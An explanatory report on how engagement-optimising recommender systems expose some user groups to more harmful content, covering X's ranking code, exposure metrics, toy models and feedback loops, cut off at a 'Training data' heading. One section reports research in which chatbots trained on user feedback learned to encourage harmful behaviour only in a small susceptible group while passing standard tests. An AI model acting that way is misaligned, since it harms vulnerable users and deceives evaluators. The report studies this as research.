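# Unequal exposure to harmful content in recommender systems: causes, measurement and remedies

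## What a recommender system optimises, and what unequal harm means

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock to show to a particular person. Online shops use them to suggest products, job sites to suggest vacancies, and music services to suggest songs. On social media they fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that appears when someone opens the app. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended items now make up most of what people consume on such platforms.

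Some of this content harms some of the people who see it. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, cite two cases: YouTube kept showing fertility advertisements to infertile women who had tried to opt out, and TikTok's algorithm recommended material about eating disorders. A platform's typical user may almost never see harmful material while a minority has a feed full of it. "Unequal exposure to harmful content" means this difference between people, or groups of people, on the same platform.

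### How a feed comes together

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to describe, because it has published much of its code. Twitter released a first version in March 2023, and X released a new one in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). In August X added the numbers that set the ranking, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. The order of the steps in that code is still typical of the industry.

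When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the system first fetches a record of what that person recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidates, the posts that might go into the feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the others come from strangers. According to the documentation X (2026) published with its May update, the system finds strangers' posts using two neural networks. One turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn also looks for strangers' posts this way, using embeddings from a large language model. Bekavac and Mayer found that, in the 2025 version of X's code, a single feed started from about 1,700 candidates.

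Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. Most are actions a platform wants, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or lingering on the post. Four signal displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. None of the 15 measures harm, so a user who watches a harmful video to the end without reporting it generates the same signals as a satisfied user.

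The next step turns the 15 probabilities into one score per post:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight, the value the platform puts on that action. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, stress that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

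A made-up example shows how much hangs on that judgement. It uses only three actions and keeps likes and reposts at their 2023 weights.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 5% | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| Insulting claim | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.440 | 0.185 |

Changing the reply weight from the old value to the new one moves the photo above the insult, although the forecasts are identical. Weights are easy to change and platforms change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of the 2023 release. An auditor therefore needs to know which weights applied on the dates under study, but an outside auditor may be unable to find out. X left the weights out of its 2025 release, and Bekavac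 and Mayer could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

After scoring the posts, the system lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that one person does not fill the feed, and adjusts the scores of posts by strangers. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and runs a last set of filters for spam, violence, gore and similar content. Finally, it mixes in advertisements. The system accounts for harm mainly through the filters and the negative weights. Harmful posts that the filters miss are ranked on predicted engagement like any other post.

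In the last step, the system logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers use those logs to train the next version of the model. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people can only react to what they have seen, so a missing click may mean that a user dislikes a kind of item or that the system never offered it. Because each model learns from logs of what the previous one showed, a small difference between two users can grow over time.

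### Policy, reward and engagement

The whole chain from candidates to feed is a *recommendation policy*, the rule by which a system chooses which items to show each user. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial which actions work best. Few production recommenders use reinforcement learning, and De Pasquale and colleagues call such methods largely experimental. But every recommender has a policy, and an audit examines that policy.

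The *reward* is the number that engineers build the policy to increase, such as clicks, watch time or daily use. On X, the weighted score is the predicted reward for showing one post. This score consists almost entirely of *engagement*, what users do with an item (click, watch, like, comment), whether or not they are glad to have seen it.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) supports that last qualification. The study asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in each user's two feeds, "For You" and the feed of accounts the user follows. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach "For You" than posts in line with them. Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, according to Stanford HAI's report on the study, *Your 'For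 You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). This undercuts the idea that engagement measures approval, as does the fact that the log records an angry reply and a grateful one as the same event. Disagreement is not harm, however, and many people want to read their opponents.

Platforms also use engagement to guide decisions about the system itself. They typically test a change on a random sample of users and compare the results with everyone else's. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes two such trials of a new way of gathering candidates on TikTok, in which engagement rose by about 4.1% for the category of content the method targets and by about 0.01% overall. Both figures are averages, so the 0.01% gain could hide a much worse feed for a small group of users.

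A *greedy policy* always shows the item with the highest predicted immediate reward. X's policy is nearly greedy because it sorts items by score and shows the top ones, with filters and a rule against repeated authors as the main exceptions. A policy can instead optimise for long-term reward, for example by not showing the most clickable video today because the user is more likely to stay for years without it. Researchers are working on this, but De Pasquale and colleagues point out that the data are sparse and the feedback comes late. Greedy ranking remains the basic strategy and is one reason some groups see more harmful content than others.

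### Harm exposure and the exposure gap

*Harm exposure* is how much harmful content the system shows a user, under a stated definition of harmful. The definition has to come first because people differ in what they consider harmful. Kovacs and colleagues work with content warnings that users write for one another. One of their examples is the death of an animal in a film, which some viewers want to avoid and others do not mind. Harm exposure counts what appeared on the screen, and does not measure whether it harmed the viewer, which is harder to establish.

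Platforms and regulators often want a single figure, and the obvious one is *prevalence*: harmful views as a share of all views. Suppose that 10% of users have feeds that are half harmful, that the other 90% see nothing harmful, and that everyone views the same number of posts. Then

prevalence = 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 0% = 5%

A platform on which 5% of every user's feed is harmful has the same prevalence. If users on both platforms see 200 posts a day, everyone on the second sees 10 harmful posts, while on the first most people see none and one in ten sees 100. An auditor who receives only the 5% figure cannot tell the two platforms apart.

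Prevalence also depends on how much each user scrolls. If the heavily exposed tenth scrolls twice as much as everyone else, it accounts for about 18% of views, and prevalence rises to about 9% even though the mix of content in each feed stays the same. The exposure of the most heavily exposed users, or *tail exposure*, therefore needs its own measurement.

An *exposure gap* is the difference or the ratio between two groups' harm exposure. If 2% of one group's feed is harmful and 6% of another's, the difference is four percentage points and the ratio is three. If both figures halve, the difference falls to two points but the ratio stays at three, so a platform could use the same data to report that the gap has narrowed or that it hasn't changed.

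*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Researchers or their software run test accounts to see what the system recommends to a given profile. The experiment compared the "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which lists posts from followed accounts in chronological order. "For You" amplified toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts. For right-leaning accounts the change was −4.0%, which was not statistically different from zero. The gap between the two groups was 84.3 percentage points.

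This result shows a gap in *amplification*, meaning what the algorithm adds to the material that followed accounts already supply. It does not establish which group saw more toxic posts. If the "Following" feed were 5% toxic for left-leaning accounts and 10% toxic for right-leaning ones, the same amplification would make "For You" about 9% toxic for the left and 9.6% for the right. The right would still see slightly more toxic content, despite having no amplification. Harm exposure therefore better reflects what users experience, although amplification is the better measure of the algorithm's contribution. The figures also describe X in 2024, before the company replaced its ranking model.

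### Fairness to users and fairness to creators

Computer scientists have written a lot about fairness in recommendation, but mostly about problems other than unequal harm. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender as a system that allocates information to users and exposure to items. *User-side fairness* concerns how the system treats users, and *item-side fairness* concerns how it treats items and, through them, the people who make or sell them. The survey covers more than 60 papers and classifies 47 works under item fairness and 30 under user fairness, including seven under both.

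Even the user-side work is mostly about how well recommendations suit people, rather than about harm. Rampisela (2025) explains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that user-side fairness typically means recommendations are equally effective for everyone, such as people of different ages. Item-side fairness usually means a fair share of exposure. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that evaluations of fairness methods centre on accuracy and exposure, with less attention to what individual users experience. Kovacs and colleagues say that researchers have studied bias and fairness more than sensitive or harmful content.

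A recommender system can be equally accurate for two groups and still expose one of them to more harmful content. A system that predicts clicks equally well for teenagers and adults would satisfy the usual user-side test. But if the teenagers click more on videos about extreme dieting, accurate predictions will put more of those videos in their feeds. De Pasquale and colleagues argue similarly that even a perfect predictor would not allocate attention fairly, because part of the unfairness comes from how ranking assigns positions rather than from prediction errors. Making a model more accurate may therefore leave an exposure gap unchanged or widen it.

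The word "exposure" is also used differently in the two literatures. Exposure is good for creators, and fairness to them means giving them enough of it, but exposure to a harmful item is bad for users.

How a recommender treats creators matters to an audit of harm when it changes what users see. A rule that gives more places to little-known creators takes those places from other items, and it shows unfamiliar material to people who may not want it. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* reports that pushing unfamiliar material equally on all users can burden some more than others. Wang and colleagues warn that fairness to users and fairness to items can conflict.

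### The order of an audit

Finding out whether a platform exposes its users unequally to harmful content, and addressing any inequality, involves eight tasks. Their order matters because each choice limits the later ones.

1. Learn how a policy can produce a gap and how the gap can grow. The suspected cause determines which data are worth collecting.
2. Define harm, and say to whom the content is harmful.
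3. Define the groups of users to compare.
4. Choose the measure that will express the gap, preferably before seeing any results.
5. Collect data on what each group sees.
6. Find the cause. Some gaps would exist without the algorithm, for instance because of whom people choose to follow.
7. Judge whether the gap is unfair.
8. Change the policy, then measure again.

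## Why a reward-maximising policy shows some groups more harmful content

An exposure gap can arise even when nobody intends it and the system predicts every click correctly. This can happen on a hypothetical platform with only two groups of users and two kinds of item.

### Two groups, two kinds of item

Group A makes up 90% of users and group B the other 10%. For each place in a feed, the system chooses between an ordinary item and a harmful one. The reward is the chance of a click.

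| Group | Share of users | Reward from an ordinary item | Reward from a harmful item | What a greedy policy shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Only ordinary items |
| B | 10% | 0.30 | 0.35 | Only harmful items |

Under a greedy policy, people in A never see a harmful item and people in B see nothing else, so the exposure gap is 100 percentage points and prevalence is 10%. The average reward per place is

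0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.305

A policy that showed no harmful items would have a reward of 0.300. The platform gets 1.7% more clicks than that by filling the feeds of a tenth of its users with harmful content.

The gain is small because B is small and clicks on harmful items only slightly more than on ordinary ones, but neither fact reduces B's exposure. If B were 1% of users, the gain would shrink to 0.17%, but each person in B would see the same feed, because the policy chooses separately for each user. If B clicked on harmful items 30.1% of the time instead of 35%, B's feed would still be entirely harmful, because the policy picks the item with the higher reward, however small the difference. At the original 35%, a penalty of slightly more than 0.05 on harmful items would therefore remove them all from B's feed (see "Changing the policy to reduce the gap").

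The system does not need a record of who belongs to B, because their click history is enough. The members of B might be teenagers or people with an eating disorder, or they might have nothing in common except what they click on.

Clicks are also a misleading measure of which group is worse off. B's average reward is 0.35 and A's is 0.30, so an auditor who took clicks as a sign of good service would conclude that the platform favours B. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) compares groups by reward, measuring the difference between them before and after optimising a policy without a fairness constraint. On income data, the average rewards of two gender groups rose from 0.498 and 0.501 to 0.902 and 0.737, so the difference grew from 0.003 to 0.165. That comparison makes sense when reward means benefit, but when the reward is clicks and some of the clicks are on harmful items,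 the group with the higher reward may be worse off.

### When items vary

Real items differ, and some harmful posts are far more clickable than others. Suppose, then, that the difference between the harmful item's reward and the ordinary item's reward changes from one place in the feed to the next. It follows a bell curve around the old averages, which are −0.10 for A and +0.05 for B, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.10. The harmful item wins whenever the difference is above zero. For A that means landing at least one standard deviation above the average, and for B it means landing no more than half a standard deviation below it:

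harmful share for A = P(Z > 1) = 15.9%

harmful share for B = P(Z > −0.5) = 69.1%

Here Z is a variable that follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result depends heavily on the spread:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Harmful share, A | Harmful share, B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first model) | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 82 |
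| 0.10 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 53 |
| 0.20 | 30.9% | 59.9% | 29 |

More variation narrows the gap between the groups but increases overall exposure to harmful content. At a spread of 0.10, B's exposure has fallen by 31 percentage points, but A, which is nine times as large, now sees harmful items in about one place in six, up from none. Prevalence has therefore more than doubled, from 10% to 21%. B still receives about a third of all harmful views, although it makes up a tenth of the users.

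Harmful content also adds more reward now. The average reward is about 0.314, or 4.8% more than under the harmless policy, because the system can pick out the harmful items that each person is unusually likely to click on. Roughly half of the extra clicks come from A. A platform that removed all harmful items would therefore lose more reward than in the first model.

The levels in the table are too high for a real platform because the model offers one harmful candidate for every ordinary one. If each harmful item competed with many ordinary items, both groups would see fewer harmful items, but the ratio between the groups would grow. Only the most clickable harmful items would still be shown, and those reach the top of the ranking much more often for group B.

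### When the system cannot tell the groups apart

In the examples so far, personalisation harms B because the system has learned what B clicks on. A system that has not learned this can also harm B, by failing to personalise its recommendations.

Take a new item that earns 0.40 from A and 0.10 from B, and that is harmful only to B. It might be a weight-loss video that most people find useful and that people recovering from an eating disorder try to avoid. If the system cannot distinguish the two groups, it has only the average to go on:

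0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.37

This average is higher than the ordinary item's 0.30, so the policy shows the video to everyone. People in B get a feed full of something that harms them and that they hardly ever click on. They are too few for their low click rate to bring the average below 0.30. The policy would stop showing the video only if B made up more than a third of all users.

Here better personalisation would help. A system that could tell the groups apart would show the video to A and the ordinary item to B, which would end B's exposure and raise the average reward from 0.37 to 0.39. In the first model, however, personalisation causes the exposure. The harmful item's average reward across all users is only 0.215, so a system that treated everyone alike would never show it.

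| Item | System tells the groups apart | System treats everyone alike |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item that B clicks on more (A 0.20, B 0.35) | B sees it, A does not | Nobody sees it |
| Item harmful to B that B avoids (A 0.40, B 0.10) | A sees it, B does not | Everybody sees it |

An auditor who finds a gap in exposure can use click rates as a first clue to its cause. If the more exposed group engages heavily with the harmful items, the system is probably targeting that group. If the group scrolls past them, the system is probably choosing its feed based on the majority's taste. Both can happen on one platform. The system has no click history for a new account, so it has to treat the owner much like an average user, but it may start targeting them some weeks later.

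### Engagement and what people want

Both failures would exist even if every click were a considered choice. Often it isn't, and that adds a further cause.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. The host cannot tell which from the empty bowl alone, and may refill it out of kindness.

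Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. The user goes through items one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to grip the impulsive self, and each item grips it with probability p. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the content's "moreishness". On average,

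items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, the user stays longer and benefits less. Sessions are longest when the visit is worth nothing to the user, and if the content then becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits. A platform that tracks only session length sees sessions steadily lengthen until the user leaves for no apparent reason. It also cannot distinguish a user who views eight items because they are gripping (benefit 2) from one who views eight because they stay interesting for longer (q = 0.875, benefit 8).

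Kleinberg and colleagues model a single user, but they remark in a footnote that the inner conflict works differently in different people. That difference is enough to produce unequal exposure. If a certain kind of video has a moreishness of zero for most people and 0.75 for a minority, the minority will appear in the logs as its keenest viewers, and a policy that maximises viewing will send them more of it. The platform in this model means well but mistakes behaviour for preference. The model is purely theoretical, and it doesn't imply that gripping content is always bad. In one example, content that grips the impulsive self is also more enjoyable, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

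Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The table gives the difference between the ranked and recent tweets in standard deviations.

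| What participants reported | Effect of the ranking algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the ones they would have seen without ranking, but they liked the political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own trials had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. A person whose feed is mostly political may be worse off with ranking even though the average user gains a little, but the study did not test this.

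Because the study compares two feeds for the same people, it is good evidence that ranking for engagement selects angrier material than a feed based only on whom they follow. It is weaker evidence about gaps between groups. The increases in partisanship and hostility appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The researchers captured only the top of the feed at a single moment, under a ranking model that X has since replaced.

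### One set of weights for everyone

The study of X users' values described in the previous section found a difference between groups that involves one kind of engagement, replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions in the autumn of 2024. Yet replies were where people engaged with posts at odds with their values. Democrats in the study replied to such posts and then received more of them. Ziv Epstein and colleagues did not establish why Democrats were more affected, but Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike, or that X may contain more right-wing material.

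Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X had since changed the system. Bier said the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that make people angry enough to respond, and that giving this prediction 15 times more weight for friends' posts in the scoring formula had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Recommender systems usually apply the same weights to every user. In the previous section's made-up example, a reply weight of 13.5 gave the insulting claim a score of 0.440 and the holiday photo 0.335, so the claim ranked first. Suppose that people in group B reply only to object. Their replies are then no sign of value and should have a weight of zero, which would put the photo first, by 0.200 to 0.035. A system that uses 13.5 for everyone can therefore show group B the insulting claim even if it predicts their replies perfectly.

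Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at LinkedIn, analyse this problem in general terms in *From Models to Systems*. Their example is a job site where one group wants attractive-sounding jobs and another wants jobs that suit their background. Clicks are a better guide to what the first group wants, while applications are better for the second. Companies usually weight these signals the same way for everyone, partly because using different weights for different demographic groups could count as discrimination. In tests, standard methods of tuning the weights tended to favour the majority's preferences.

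They also derive an upper limit on the resulting gap in "utility", meaning how much each group gets out of the recommendations by its own standards. It applies to users who look identical to the system and differ only in their group. For each predicted action, write w for the shared weight, w\*(A) and w\*(B) for the weights that would suit each group, f for the predicted probability and e for the size of the prediction error. The gap is then at most the average, added up over all the actions, of

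|w\*(A) − w\*(B)| × e + |w − w\*(A)| × f + |w − w\*(B)| × f

Better prediction makes e smaller but does not change the distances between the weights. An audit that checks each predictive model separately, and finds each equally accurate for both groups, can therefore miss the problem. The formula gives only an upper bound on the gap, so it does not prove that the gap on any actual platform is large.

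Hsu and colleagues find another weak point earlier in the process, in the step that gathers candidate posts. Engineers often build this step around a single outcome, such as clicks. If it leaves out harmless posts that B would value, no choice of weights can get those posts shown to B.

### Too little data about small groups

A greedy policy shows whatever looks best on the evidence so far, and it has less evidence about small groups. Suppose a platform tries a harmless new kind of video on 100 randomly chosen users, of whom 90 belong to group A and 10 to group B. People in B would click on it 40% of the time, which is more often than they click on harmful items (35%). But with only ten trials, there is a 38% chance that the video gets three clicks or fewer from B and so looks worse than the harmful items. A greedy policy would then stop showing the video to B, so it would never collect the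 data to correct the mistake. B would keep seeing harmful items even though the harmless video would have earned more clicks.

Researchers study this problem with "bandits", mathematical models of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a classic example in which a greedy gambler starts by trying two machines once each. If the better machine happens to lose and the worse one happens to win, the gambler may never try the better one again. The usual solution is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that does not look best in order to learn about it.

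Exploration can burden a minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a navigation app and two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 19 in 20 can use only the bottom bridge, and 1 in 20 can use either. The app follows a standard rule that favours options it has little data on. It quickly gathers data on the top bridge from the majority, so it sends minority drivers who can use either bridge to the bottom one to collect data there. If the top bridge is faster, those drivers lose time because the majority also uses the app. With only minority drivers, the app would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those who can use either to the top one.

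Over T drivers, the minority's total loss compared with always taking the best route grows in proportion to √T. If the minority had the app to itself, the loss would stay below a fixed limit. But if the bottom bridge is the faster one, the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the better of the two outcomes in every case.

The same paper also shows that when users and options vary enough, a greedy algorithm does almost as well as any other, both for the minority and for the whole population, because this variety supplies data that would otherwise require deliberate exploration. Large platforms have plenty of variety, but the proof assumes that the same formula links observable features to rewards for both groups. The result may not hold on a platform that does not record what sets B apart. Slow learning under a greedy policy is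 therefore a cause to check for rather than assume, especially with small groups and new kinds of content.

### Language models that singled out susceptible users

The most direct demonstration of targeting comes from chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Like a feed that maximises clicks, such a model gets better at whatever makes its users respond.

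In one of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users, called "gameable", gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sound advice. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well almost always in this setting. They then repeatedly collected conversations, recorded the feedback and retrained the model.

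Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information in the conversation, which might suggest that someone depended heavily on the therapist. The model still learned to target them when this information did not describe them as gullible.

The two-group model explains why it is enough for 2% of users to be gameable. A system that treats the two groups differently loses no reward from the other 98%, so even a tiny gain from the 2% raises the total. This also explains why the change did not show up in averages. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

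The experiment used a language model to simulate users, and the researchers decided in advance that 2% of them would reward harmful advice. The results show that this kind of training can find such a group if it exists, but not how large the group is among real users or whether real users would be as easy to identify. Unlike a chatbot, which can write a reply to suit one person, a recommender has to choose among existing posts. The models were small ones from 2024, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

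A trial with real users supports part of this explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart reactions. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the version without this training. Its helpfulness score fell by about 16%, and its safety score also fell. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, apparently because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not examine whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, so the evidence that such systems target them still comes from simulation.

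### Does the policy only give people what they want?

A defender of the platform could reply that B sees more harmful content because B prefers it. This reply has some merit. Participants in the Twitter study liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall. Many people also knowingly choose violent films or bitter arguments, and it would be paternalistic for a platform to override all such choices.

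Several of the mechanisms above do not simply give users what they want. People in group B click on the weight-loss video only 10% of the time, but the policy still shows it to them because group A likes it. They would have clicked more if the policy had kept showing them the harmless new video. And when the platform chooses to count a reply as 13.5, the feed reflects the platform's judgement as well as the user's.

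The reply fits best in the first model, where B does click more on harmful items, but even there it proves less than it seems to. People in B click on 35% of harmful items and 30% of ordinary ones. The policy turns this mild preference into an entirely harmful feed because it always picks the items with the highest click rate. Showing items in proportion to their click rates would make B's feed 54% harmful, but it would also make A's feed 40% harmful, so it is not a remedy.

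People's stated preferences also differ from what their engagement suggests. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which users set how much weight their feeds should give to different values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. But stated preferences are not a safe guide to harm. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by what that person had asked to see, the feeds became less angry, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own political side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

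The defender is right about the cause of the gap for the remaining people in B, who want the harmful content, have thought about it and would say so if asked. The content is still harmful even though they want it. The section "Judging whether a gap is unfair" discusses whether the platform wrongs them by supplying it.

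## How feedback loops widen the gap

The two-group model in the previous section treated click rates as fixed, but on a real platform they change, partly in response to what the platform has already shown. In a *feedback loop*, the items a system shows change people's behaviour, or the data about them, and that change alters what the system shows next. Four such loops affect exposure to harmful content. They involve users' tastes, the model's training data, users' decisions to stay or leave, and the supply of content and advertisements.

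### Taste and prediction

When a user watches a harmful video that the system has shown them, the system raises its predicted score for similar videos and shows more of them. Watching may also increase the user's taste for such videos, in which case the higher score is correct by the time the system acts on it.

Take two users who are almost alike. For each place in their feeds, a greedy policy chooses between an ordinary item, with a score of 0.30 for both users, and a harmful one. The harmful item's score starts at 0.31 for the first user and 0.29 for the second. Each harmful view moves that score 2% of the way to 0.50, and each ordinary view moves it 2% of the way to 0.20. The first user therefore sees only harmful items and the second only ordinary ones. After n items the scores are

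first user: 0.50 − 0.19 × 0.98ⁿ

second user: 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.98ⁿ

| Items seen | First user's score | Second user's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 35 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The exposure gap is total from the first item, because a greedy policy fills the whole feed with whichever kind of item has even a slight lead. The difference in scores then grows, which makes the gap harder to undo. At the start, five ordinary items in a row would bring the first user's score below 0.30 and end the harmful feed. After 35 harmful items, it would take 36 ordinary ones. Chance events early on can also change the outcome. If a friend had sent the second user three harmful videos at the beginning, that user's score would have risen from 0.29 to 0.302, and the policy would have kept recommending harmful items. An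 auditor who arrives after 35 items finds two people with clearly different tastes and may conclude that the system only reflected them.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls a system degenerate if the user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. In the weak form, the interests keep passing any given limit but may return in between, while in the strong form they eventually stay beyond it. In simulations of several recommenders, a greedy one with accurate knowledge of the user degenerated faster than all the others except one built to seek out the items on which interest changes fastest. Better prediction thus speeds up the loop. Random exploration and a steady supply of new items slowed it.

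One weakness of that model is that a reaction to one item carries no information about similar items, as *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) points out. The paper's own model represents users and items by embeddings, so a click on one video raises the scores of similar items. It assumes that users always like items with positive scores slightly more than the system estimates, and items with negative scores slightly less. When the system corrects its estimates, its next recommendations become more one-sided, and the user's taste shifts again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process stays at rest only if the user is completely indifferent to every item, and that even this state is unstable because any slight preference grows.

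In simulations with 100,000 items, some users already leaned towards a rare "problematic" type. The chance of recommending that type to them kept rising as they continued to use the system, whether it made up 1% of the items or only 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones served as a "bridge" to them. The rarity of problematic items in the catalogue therefore does not protect users who already lean towards them.

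The users whose tastes shift most readily drifted furthest, so two groups that start with the same tastes under the same policy can end up with different exposure because one is more impressionable. The proof assumes this drift, however, and how far real people's tastes follow their feeds is an empirical question.

A trial at Facebook, where three of the four researchers worked, provides indirect evidence about the feedback loop. The team selected users whose video views over a week were more than 25% borderline nudity, which the rules allowed. It multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. The two groups began with about the same exposure, but the treated group saw progressively less over three weeks. Because the penalty was constant, the growing difference is consistent with a feedback loop in which lower exposure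 leads to further reductions, although the study did not isolate that cause. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, which suggests that these users had been getting more borderline nudity than was good even for engagement.

### Lingering in distress

The models above treat watching a video as a sign of liking it. Suppose two people each watch 45 seconds of a video in which someone lists the very small meals they ate that day. One viewer is looking for recipes, while the other is recovering from anorexia and comparing each meal with their own. The system records the same watch time for both and raises the score of similar videos for both.

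Interviews suggest that this happens often to people with eating disorders. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports how 17 people aged 18 to 25 in the UK described eating-disorder content on TikTok. In one recurring pattern, "View One, See More", a participant watched a single unhelpful video and then got a stream of them. Another, "Morbid Curiosity", is a strong impulse to watch such a video despite knowing that it will do harm. In a third pattern, participants watched videos that support recovery and then found material promoting eating disorders in their feeds. A system that groups videos by subject places these two kinds of content close together. One participant had tried the "not interested" button and felt that the app was working against her.

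Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports similar accounts from 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. Some felt "bombarded" with diet and fitness advertisements after engaging with eating-disorder material, so the feedback loop affected advertisements as well as the feed. Many also found advice and support for recovery on the same platforms.

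The interviews are good evidence of what it is like to live with the loop and of a specific way it can produce wrong inferences about people, but they cannot establish how common this is. Parnell and colleagues recruited through eating-disorder charities, most of their participants were young women with experience of anorexia, and they left out 13 other interviewees who had not discussed TikTok's effects on them. Participants also could not see why a video had appeared. A European Commission press release of July 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, mentions a separate investigation of "rabbit hole" effects on the two platforms, then still under way.

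### Training data

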